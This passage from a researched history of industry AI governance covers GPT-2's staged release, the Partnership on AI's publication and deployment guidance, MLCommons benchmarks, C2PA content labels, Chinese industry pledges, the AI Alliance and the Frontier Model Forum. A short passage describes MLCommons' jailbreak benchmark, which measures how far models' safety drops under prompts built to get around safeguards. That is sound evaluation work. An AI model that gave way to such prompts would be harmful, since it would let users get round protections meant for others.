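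The Partnership has also begun to check whether companies follow part of the guidance it published in 2023 on deploying foundation models, the large general models on which many products run. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for the 2026 edition of this review, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They assessed how far 13 developers had improved in publishing data on usage, research on effects on society, incidents and policy violations, and feedback from users.

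Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) records moderate progress on incidents and violations among the leading companies and limited progress among the others. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies collected feedback on security risks more readily than on broader safety concerns. The Partnership also warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly let developers disclose information privately.

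This published comparison goes beyond anything the Partnership did before 2021, because it can embarrass a company. It is still a weak form of verification. The reviewers could see only what companies chose to publish, and a developer that does badly loses only some reputation. The comparison also covers disclosure after release, so a lab that cut short its pre-release testing to beat a rival could still score well.

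In July 2026, during the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, the organisation announced a yearly independent report on responsible AI and a Global AI Progress Hub, an online platform where organisations will document their own actions and results. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," said Finlay, who co-led the dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. "What it lacks is proof" (Partnership on AI, 2026). A few days before the announcement, she had offered aviation as a model in her essay *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). Flying became very safe, she wrote, because governments chose in 1944 to build a common system through an international agency.

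Unlike a voluntary partnership, that agency belongs to states, which can make its standards law. In a September interview for GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026), Finlay called for stronger independent evaluation of AI systems and said the remaining challenge was implementation by companies, governments and international bodies. The Partnership plans to open the Progress Hub to the public in spring 2027.

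## Shared rules for releasing risky models, 2019 to 2023

Before some of them founded the Forum, competing labs came closest to coordinating on when to publish research or release models that someone could misuse. The Partnership's tenets did not address this question. OpenAI raised it in 2019 by withholding one of its own models.

### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text). It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on eight million web pages. Given the opening of a text, it could often continue it for a page or more. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, its training code and its data.

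OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for this reason, though it called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that holding it back would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

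In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with a schedule it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions over the year while selected research partners studied those it still withheld. MIT Technology Review described the change as a revised stance.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model |
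| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something as capable |
| August | 774 million | Partners were studying this version and the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

Some of the partners' findings were worrying. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

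OpenAI treated the small gap between 6.72 and 6.91 as a reason to release the full model. This is a weakness of releasing in stages, because each version can look like a minor step from the last even when the steps add up to a large one.

### Why one lab's restraint is not enough

Several other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that distributes machine-learning models, built a chatbot on GPT-2 and withheld the chatbot's large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model, and studied how to detect its output. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a version of its text generator that matched the version of GPT-2 that was public at the time.

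Some developers were less affected by OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. NVIDIA trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model as large as the full version. By November, other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI still finished its release schedule, to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

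Thorough testing, discussed earlier, makes a lab's own product safer whatever its rivals do. But withholding a model prevents someone from mass-producing fake news only if other labs withhold equivalent models too, since that person needs only one published model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little one lab can achieve. Suppose that n groups can each build the model and that each decides independently to publish it with probability r. The probability that at least one of them publishes is

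1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each of five groups independently has a one in five chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 67 per cent. It falls to 59 per cent if one group resolves never to publish, and to 41 per cent if all five become half as likely to publish. A modest norm that everyone shares therefore reduces the chance of publication more than one group abstaining completely.

Developers' release decisions influence one another, which can make restraint more fragile. In May 2019 OpenAI cited other groups' ability to train a comparable model as one reason for releasing the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. AI21 limited its own release to the size of the largest public version. A norm of matching the largest public model limits releases only until someone publishes a larger one.

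OpenAI's gradual release delayed the full model by nine months. The lack of strong evidence of misuse could mean that this approach worked or that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared, and one case is not enough to tell which. OpenAI's staff also found it hard to talk candidly with other developers about unreleased, proprietary systems, and often did not know whom to contact or what process to follow. A standing body could help with these problems, and OpenAI took the question to the Partnership.

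### The Partnership's advice on publication

The Partnership and OpenAI co-hosted a dinner on publication norms between the first two GPT-2 releases and began a research collaboration soon afterwards. The work that followed included workshops, consultations and research into how biologists and computer security researchers handle dangerous findings. Participants disagreed widely. Some thought the uses of their research were not their concern, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do.

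The result was the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published on 6 May, which contained two recommendations for each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should report their motivation, the possible consequences of their work and the computing power it took, and should make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. The computing figure helps others to judge how easily a malicious group could train a similar model.
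- **Research leaders** should review possible harms early, when a project is still easy to change, and commend staff who point them out.
- **Conferences and journals** should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and should send risky papers to a separate panel with wider expertise. Such a panel might ask for redactions, a staged release or access to the code for vetted people only.

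The Partnership kept the two kinds of review apart because authors would describe fewer dangers if describing them could get a paper rejected. It also acknowledged that its advice could backfire. A published list of misuses might guide malicious readers, and a company might discuss minor risks at length to draw attention away from those in its main business.

No company signed the recommendations. Staff from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed or commented, but the Partnership cautioned that the text did not represent the views of any member. The Partnership assigned nobody to check whether labs followed the advice.

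There is little evidence of adoption, and the timing makes it hard to interpret. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work, and in March 2021 it announced a checklist covering similar ground. Both came before the white paper, so the Partnership was supporting a change already under way. Some companies reviewed research internally but rarely published the details.

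Two proposals from 2021 would have added an outside check. The Partnership suggested exploring an advisory body like the American board that advises on biological research with dangerous uses, though it noted that the board had once recommended redacting a study and then reversed itself after the manuscript was revised. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by Stanford researchers, went further and proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who tested a model early. Auditors who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results, and the board would remove that fear. Later documents from the companies and the Partnership did not include such a board.

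The white paper was mostly about research papers, while labs were increasingly releasing products. The Partnership listed setting common rules for deploying products as future work.

### Three companies' practices for language models

Since June 2020, OpenAI had offered its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model on the company's computers and receive a reply. The company keeps the model's weights (its trained parameters), so it can watch for abuse and cut off customers, and it earns money from the service. OpenAI had lost attention and goodwill among researchers when it withheld a model in 2019, but withholding models was now part of its business. Its decision to keep later models behind an API is therefore weak evidence that publication norms had become established. The Partnership had observed that outsiders struggle to distinguish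 caution about harm from the protection of valuable technology.

On 2 June 2022 OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere, which all sold access to language models, issued joint recommendations based on their experience of running APIs in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They advised developers to prohibit misuse by publishing terms that ban uses such as spam and fraud, and to enforce those terms with content filters, limits on use and approval of customers' applications. To reduce accidental harm, they recommended evaluating models and documenting their weaknesses. They also recommended working with others, which included seeking broad input, publishing lessons about misuse and ensuring decent conditions for workers who review the models' output.

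Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave statements of support, as did researchers at Stanford and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute. They praised the effort but did not promise to follow the practices. Stanford's Percy Liang wanted academics, companies and civil society to have more say in developing detailed norms.

The three companies created no inspection or complaints procedure, set no test that a model had to pass, and named no circumstances in which a developer should hold one back. Because they wrote the list from their own experience, following much of it would not show that the list had changed what they did. The list may still have helped smaller companies that wanted a starting point, but the three companies did not publish how many had adopted it.

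Such agreement did not cover every developer. Later that year, Stability AI, which had not signed, began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. A developer can shut down a hosted service but cannot recall copies of the weights, so staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure.

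### The Partnership's guidance for foundation models

The Partnership's next attempt was the most detailed. In 2023 it announced a plan for "Shared Protocols" for releasing large models (Partnership on AI, *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, 2023). After a workshop with IBM in April and months of meetings, it released a draft for public comment in London on 24 October, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. People from more than 40 institutions took part. The working group included staff from Anthropic, Apple, Google, DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as researchers and civil society groups.

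*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), from the Partnership on AI, contains up to 22 guidelines covering a model's life from early research to retirement. They include assessing risks before training, letting outsiders test the model, reporting incidents and setting criteria for withdrawing it. Most guidelines have "baseline" practices, which are a suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices, which go further. Developers find the relevant guidelines on a website by choosing the type of model and then the type of release.

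| Type of model | What places a model there | Examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised, narrow purpose | A tightly defined task with little potential for harm | Music generators |
| Advanced narrow and general purpose | Broad abilities, realistic synthetic content, or high-risk uses such as biology | GPT-4, Claude, Llama, voice imitation |
| Paradigm-shifting or frontier | A significant advance on the state of the art, or other signs such as the ability to take actions in the world | Extremely large multimodal models |

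The four types of release are internal development, release for research, access through an API or similar service, and publication of the weights for anyone to download. The safeguards generally increase with the model's capability and availability. Ten guidelines apply to a specialised model with open weights, while all 22 apply to a frontier model offered through an API.

For open models, the Partnership concentrated on what developers can do before release, because they have little control afterwards. Its baseline advice for specialised open models was to build in safety features that users could not easily remove, where this suited the model's purpose. It also recommended testing whether retraining the model could defeat those features. For openly released frontier models, its main advice was to wait. Boucher, who tried the website and blogged about it, quoted the advice to "initially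 err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" before considering open release. He read it as a polite way of telling developers not to publish such models and doubted that it was good guidance.

Senior figures from Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel praised the guidance at its launch, according to the Partnership on AI (2023). Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of the Partnership's board, called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and deploying models openly. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU also supported it but said regulation was urgently needed. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic had joined the working group but were not among the published supporters. The Partnership again stated that the text did not represent the views of the contributors or their organisations.

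Nobody signed a commitment to follow the guidance, and the Partnership on AI did not appoint anyone to check compliance. It promised yearly case examples or public reports on how the guidance worked in practice. It referred developers to organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum, then three months old, for work on developing tests of frontier models.

### Release decisions after 2023

It is unclear whether these documents changed what developers did. Developers of closed models followed many of the recommendations, such as testing for misuse and publishing model documentation. But they had started doing so before 2023, and that year the White House also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies, so the guidance may not have been the cause.

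Open-weight releases are a harder test of the Partnership's guidance because it advised developers to begin releasing frontier models with restricted access, which they might not otherwise do. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 and described the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, as a frontier-level model. Meta could still argue that the advice did not apply, because the Partnership reserved its frontier category mainly for models that significantly advanced the state of the art, a narrower use of "frontier" than the one in the introduction. The Partnership had placed GPT-4 in the middle category, and Meta's model was roughly comparable with GPT-4. However, the Partnership had also told developers to choose the higher category when in doubt, and nobody had the authority to decide which category applied.

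Under this definition, models that once counted as frontier fall into the middle category as the leading labs advance, and their open release becomes acceptable with safeguards. A sensible argument for this is that an open model adds less danger when people can already use something equally capable. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in May 2019. However, a company can monitor use of its API but not of downloaded weights, so an open model can still add danger when an equally capable one is already available through an API. How much danger open release adds was in dispute. Partnership on AI wrote that research had not yet found that open models significantly increased safety risks compared with closed ones, though they might make it easier to produce sexual images of children or of people who had not consented.

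Developers outside the Partnership also limited what its advice could achieve. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that was not a member, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. After that, an American lab would have gained little safety by withholding a comparable model, because people could use R1 instead. The GPT-2 replications had already illustrated this problem.

The following month Meta announced a policy linking its release decisions to its assessment of serious risks. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presented the policy as fulfilling a commitment made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and defended open-source AI as a way to widen access to powerful technology. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after retraining a version to be as dangerous as possible and measuring the result against its own safety framework.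 Company frameworks of this type later became the main reference for release decisions. The Partnership had recommended a very similar test for open models, but that does not establish that it influenced OpenAI. The companies instead cited Meta's Seoul commitment and OpenAI's own framework.

### The guidance in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the Partnership on AI extended its guidance and offered it to governments. In its *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), it told a US agency studying open models that suitable safeguards depended on both capability and type of release. In July it published advice on dividing responsibility between developers, the companies that host or adapt open models, and those that build applications. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), issued in November, turned this into checklists for openly released general-purpose models, frontier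 models available through an API and frontier models used internally, but not for openly released frontier models.

Little further work appeared under the same heading. In August 2026, the most recent post shown on the Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page was from 26 November 2024 and discussed what the European Union could learn from the guidance. The guidance was still online, and the latest update listed on its page, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, was from July 2024. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the guidance in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but the OECD's entry, also titled *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, describes the guidance and does not record companies using it.

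The guidance's main lasting use was as the standard for the Partnership's 2026 review of 13 developers, but the review left out the advice on staged release, outside testing and holding back a frontier model.

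## Consortia for benchmarks, content labels and open models, 2017 to 2023

The Partnership's guidance on releasing models received praise, but no one signed it. Over the same years, other industry bodies wrote standards that competitors adopted. MLCommons runs benchmarks, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for labelling images and video. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) drafts pledges for Chinese companies, and the AI Alliance promotes open models. The Global Partnership on AI, despite its name, is a body of governments.

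The results may differ for commercial reasons. Competitors may coordinate more readily on a common standard that helps each of them sell than on one that would delay a product. The four bodies mostly fit this explanation, though the Chinese alliance fits it poorly.

### MLCommons, from speed tests to safety grades

In 2018 researchers from companies and universities started MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer systems run machine-learning tasks. Each test, such as translating between English and German, had a reference version that fixed the problem, the model and a quality target. A chip maker can claim a fast result only if the output meets that target. Within the benchmark, this removes the incentive to give up quality for speed, which remains in the race between AI labs.

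Hardware companies had good reason to take part in MLPerf, since they could advertise a strong result and a weak one would not delay a product. MLPerf grew into MLCommons, a consortium that had more than 125 members by December 2024, according to AIwire (2024).

That month MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety test for language models. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that the test measures how models respond to potentially harmful prompts in twelve categories of hazard. MLCommons publishes a grade for each model, overall and by hazard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presented the test as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark for the risk and reliability of AI products.

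Peter Mattson, the founder and president of MLCommons, said in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies were putting AI into their products but had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". Askell and colleagues had identified the same problem five years earlier. A published safety grade can also help careful developers sell their products, because it lets them advertise their care.

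AILuminate, however, has no equivalent of MLPerf's quality target, and MLCommons does not ask a company to reach any particular grade before it releases a model. The grades are also partly relative. "Very Good" means that a system performed somewhat better than a reference system, so a system with that grade may still not be safe enough for a given use.

MLCommons has since drafted a second benchmark, for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It calls the drop in a model's safety under such attacks the resilience gap. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all scored below their ordinary safety ratings when attacked. In its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results, no system earned the top safety grade and three earned "Very Good". MLCommons removed the vendors' names, which is reasonable for an unfinished test but means that no vendor has yet lost business over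 a large gap.

By mid-2026 the safety benchmark covered English and French. MLCommons had planned Chinese and Hindi versions for early 2025 but still listed them as in development. The jailbreak benchmark was still a draft. Other consortium groups were working on tests for AI agents and for models that handle images as well as text, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

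### C2PA and signed content labels

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 to create an open standard for recording where digital content came from and how it was edited. Several of them stood to gain directly, since Adobe sells editing software, Truepic sells image verification, and the BBC has a reputation to protect from fakes. C2PA released its first full specification in January 2022, free of licence fees. The resulting labels are called Content Credentials.

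A photograph from a camera that supports the standard goes through these steps:

1. The camera records a set of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which device made it and what was done to it. One assertion contains a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
2. Software in the camera lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single record, called the claim.
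3. The camera signs the claim with a secret key stored on the device. A matching public key appears in a certificate that an approved authority issued for that product. C2PA notes that the camera can do this without an internet connection.
4. The camera attaches the assertions, claim, signature and certificate to the file. Together they are called a manifest.
5. If someone edits the photograph in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest, which records the edits and lists the original as an ingredient.
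6. A viewer's software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature against the public key, and checks that the authority behind the certificate is on C2PA's trust list.

If a forger changes the image, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger then changes the assertion to match the image, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature. The forger could sign a new claim with another key, but would need a certificate from an authority on the list.

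A forger can still delete the manifest. Screenshots don't carry it over, and many websites discard such data when they compress uploads. The resulting image shows no sign that it ever had a credential. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a software company's review, describes this loss of metadata as the main way the system fails in practice.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of stripping credentials. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 images on a website are AI-generated, that the generators sign 60 of those, and that no camera signs anything. If the website strips 90 per cent of the credentials, only 6 images arrive with a label. Of the 994 without one, 94 are AI-generated. That is 9.5 per cent, close to the 10 per cent for all images, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing label. If the generators signed all 100, the AI-generated share of unlabelled images would fall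 only to 9.1 per cent. If they still signed 60 but the website kept every credential, the share would fall to 4.3 per cent.

The specification lets companies add an invisible watermark that software can use to find a lost manifest online. Website owners who use Cloudflare's image service can also choose to preserve credentials, but this mainly benefits viewers and the companies that signed the images, while the burden falls on the website. Large platforms have their own labels for AI content, which do not stay with an image when it leaves the platform. Commercial incentives therefore explain why companies were quick to add C2PA signatures, which give a camera or an editor a new feature, but slower to preserve one another's signatures.

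Large AI developers joined the steering committee late. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon took seats during 2024, in that order, and TikTok followed in July 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a wider community founded by Adobe that promotes the standard, reported in *4,000 members* that companies adopting credentials in 2024 used them mainly to detect or label AI-generated material. Camera makers have come further since, and by March 2026 Google's Pixel 10 phone had credentials built in, according to *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026).

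C2PA claimed on its news page in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. Its full announcement (C2PA, 2026) referred only to "thousands" of organisations that implement the standard and contribute to its development. Neither figure measures how many images carry a credential when they reach a viewer, or how many viewers check.

C2PA has done more than most industry bodies to enforce its own standard. In its early years, getting on the interim list of trusted signers "required little more than emailing in a certificate", according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up*. In 2025 the coalition opened a conformance programme that tests products, and on 1 January 2026 it froze the interim list. Only products that pass the tests can now obtain certificates under the official list. Competitors accepted this because an unreliable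 label would be of little use to any of them.

The same arrangement gives the coalition power over whose tools count as trustworthy. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, by the research group World Privacy Forum, raises this concern, along with the risk that credentials could reveal personal information. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that governments or companies could use the system to suppress speech. The specification allows creators to opt in and to redact some data, but a company that builds a product on it could override those protections.

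### China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance

The AIIA, founded in 2017, is an industry consortium that works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Officials from a research institute under the ministry lead its working groups, so it differs from bodies that companies set up for themselves.

The alliance's early work included a joint pledge on self-discipline. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that recommendations by the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have reason to treat the alliance's pledges as a sign of what later regulations may require.

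In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support safety research.

The Chinese commitments resemble those that 16 companies had made at the Seoul summit that May, and Singer thought that Seoul had directly inspired them. The difference that matters most for racing is that the Seoul signatories promised to identify thresholds of severe risk and to say what they would do if a model crossed them, which could mean holding it back. The Chinese commitments focus instead on data security, infrastructure and safeguards for open-source models. Singer suggested that the Chinese government, which wants AI to strengthen the economy, might see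 such thresholds as too restrictive.

This case fits the commercial explanation poorly. The commitments did not obviously help anyone sell, and the ministry's backing better explains why so many rivals signed at once. The Seoul commitments are also hard to explain commercially, because Western competitors signed a promise that could delay their products. But companies can easily sign a promise without keeping it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published after the Shanghai AI conference of July 2025, described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

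At that conference a new network of Chinese safety institutions restated the alliance's commitments, with slightly more emphasis on severe risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. Its absence may mean little if the new text was a plan for further work. Several companies, reportedly including DeepSeek, had also published their own accounts that month of how they were carrying out the original promises. The 17 signatures of 2024 remain the clearest measure of the commitments' reach.

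State registration delays AI products in China. Since 2023 developers have had to register public chatbots and image generators with the government, which tests them for prohibited content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. They had registered 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Rivals accept the delay because the law imposes it on all of them.

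### The AI Alliance and the split over open models

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Dell, Intel, Oracle, Sony, NASA and many universities. The members planned to build evaluation tools, support open foundation models, improve software for AI chips and inform policymakers. MLCommons and the Partnership also joined.

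None of the four companies that had founded the Forum five months earlier joined the AI Alliance. TechTarget noted the absence of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* added Anthropic. Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, complained that discussion of AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". He answered "You know who" when Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, asked which ones he meant.

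The Frontier Model Forum and the AI Alliance divided the industry roughly by business model. The Forum limited membership to developers of frontier models, and its founders mostly sold access to models they kept private. Alliance members IBM, Dell, Intel and AMD sell computers, chips and services, and free models increase demand for these products. Companies that kept their models closed cited safety as well as competition, while Nick Clegg of Meta argued that openness allows more people to work on safety. *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* (Lazzaro, 2023) described a field that had split into camps.

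The Alliance's founding aims include safety benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, which make careful development easier. They do not cover when a member should withhold a model. The Partnership still joined, six weeks after issuing advice on restricting access to frontier models.

Companies that disagreed about open models still joined some of the same groups. Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all sit on C2PA's steering committee and work together on content labels, where their disagreement did not affect what they sold.

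In June 2025 the AI Alliance split into a research and education non-profit and a trade association, with IBM and Meta to chair both (AI Alliance, 2025). The April 2026 list of directors on the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still showed Meta's seats as "To be announced", although Meta remained a named member. By mid-2026 the Alliance had 205 member organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 open projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. These figures do not show how many developers use the projects' results.

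The trade association charges fees and spends part of them on lobbying. On its membership page, the AI Alliance warns of "a major threat that regulation could significantly block open source AI models". Its members are cooperating to avoid a possible delay to their products, which broadly fits the commercial explanation.

The Alliance's largest undertaking is Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance (2026) announced in April with Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as its science adviser. It lets organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends out only the updated weights, which the project merges into the shared model. In a first test, completed on 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained models this way. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training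 the same made the result about a third worse, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page. Training on local cultural material also changed how a model answered surveys about values without significantly changing how it behaved in open-ended use.

The partners plan to build a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. If they can secure enough money, data and computing power, they will start trying to build a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest. LeCun argues for the project on the grounds that a handful of companies should not control AI. If the partners succeed, there will be another frontier developer, and anyone will be able to use its model.

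## The founding of the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 to 2024

The Frontier Model Forum took on the most severe dangers of its own members' models. This work offered fewer commercial rewards than benchmarks and content labels, which mostly helped the companies that adopted them sell their products. On 21 July 2023, at the White House's request, seven American companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety. Four of them announced the Forum five days later.

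### The White House commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who found faults, and label AI-generated sound and images. Finally, they agreed to publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models, study harms such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

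The Forum grew out of the commitment on information sharing, in which each company agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards on frontier safety. Such a forum could also share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up technical working groups.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model already released. These clauses did not cover a model that only matched GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also noted that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect decisions to release a model. The companies had not said when to publish a model's weights either, and Meta disagreed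 with most of the others on this question.

The White House set no deadlines and appointed no inspector. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* argued that a voluntary process would need both, along with a role for civil society in the companies' internal decisions. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in comments published by CNAS (2023) that the administration had been busy on AI risk, but mostly through non-binding statements and voluntary frameworks. He said going further would take an act of Congress and international agreement.

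The administration largely agreed, calling the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming. President Biden signed the order that October, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

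### The announcement of 26 July

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in a joint statement (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). The Forum's four aims were to advance safety research, identify good practice in developing and releasing frontier models, share knowledge about risks with governments, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change. In its first year it would concentrate on research, good practice and secure channels for exchanging information, and it planned to begin with a public library of tests for frontier models.

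By September 2024 the Forum had dropped the aim of supporting beneficial uses. Its three remaining aims correspond closely to the second White House commitment and to the lower rungs of the ladder of cooperation, from shared research up to common standards. The founders did not mention racing, verifying one another's conduct, or agreeing on the pace of development.

The White House wording allowed the companies to join an existing body. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already belonged to the Partnership, and staff from all four founders were helping to draft its guidance on foundation models. The founders praised the Partnership and MLCommons for their "important contributions" and promised to explore ways of supporting them, but did not explain why they needed a third organisation. They most likely wanted a smaller one, limited to companies with similar products and secrets.

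Ee and O'Brien noted that three of the seven signatories had not joined the Forum and that it was unclear whether they would. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. According to MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety*, Meta's Nick Clegg said the company would focus on "identifying and sharing best practices". The third, Inflection, did not join. Its chief executive and most of its staff had moved to Microsoft two months earlier.

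### The test for membership

The founders limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which they first defined as models exceeding the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". This definition was hard to apply because, read literally, it excluded the most advanced existing model, which could not exceed its own capabilities.

The Forum's *Our mission* later replaced this with a definition, used for membership, of a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. If the leading developer improves steadily, a company can qualify when it is ten months behind but not when it is 14 months behind. The Forum says it set a generous threshold so that more companies could contribute.

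Technical ability is only part of the test. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page put it in 2024, an applicant also had to do the following:

- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment";
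- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's activities and help to pay for them for at least three years.

The requirement about delay is the most relevant to racing. In a stag hunt, each company takes care only if it trusts its rivals to do the same, and a rival that has shown the Forum a procedure for stopping a release gives the others some reason for that trust. The Partnership's tenets included no comparable requirement. But the Forum's requirement is weak, because a company can meet it without ever having delayed a model. The criteria also include no later re-examination and no grounds for expulsion, so meeting them is better evidence of a company's practices when it joins than of its conduct under pressure.

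The Forum still had six members in December 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer had joined, so a member worried about being overtaken by one of those companies could not learn about its safety practices through the Forum.

### Governance, money and lobbying

In October 2023 the founders appointed Chris Meserole, who had run the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as executive director. A board of representatives from the member companies oversees him. In the 2025 report, four of its six members had job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. The other two were Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon's cloud computing business. Companies usually send policy and public affairs staff to deal with governments, so their presence on the board suggests that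 members see the Forum partly as a place for policy, although technical staff attend its working groups.

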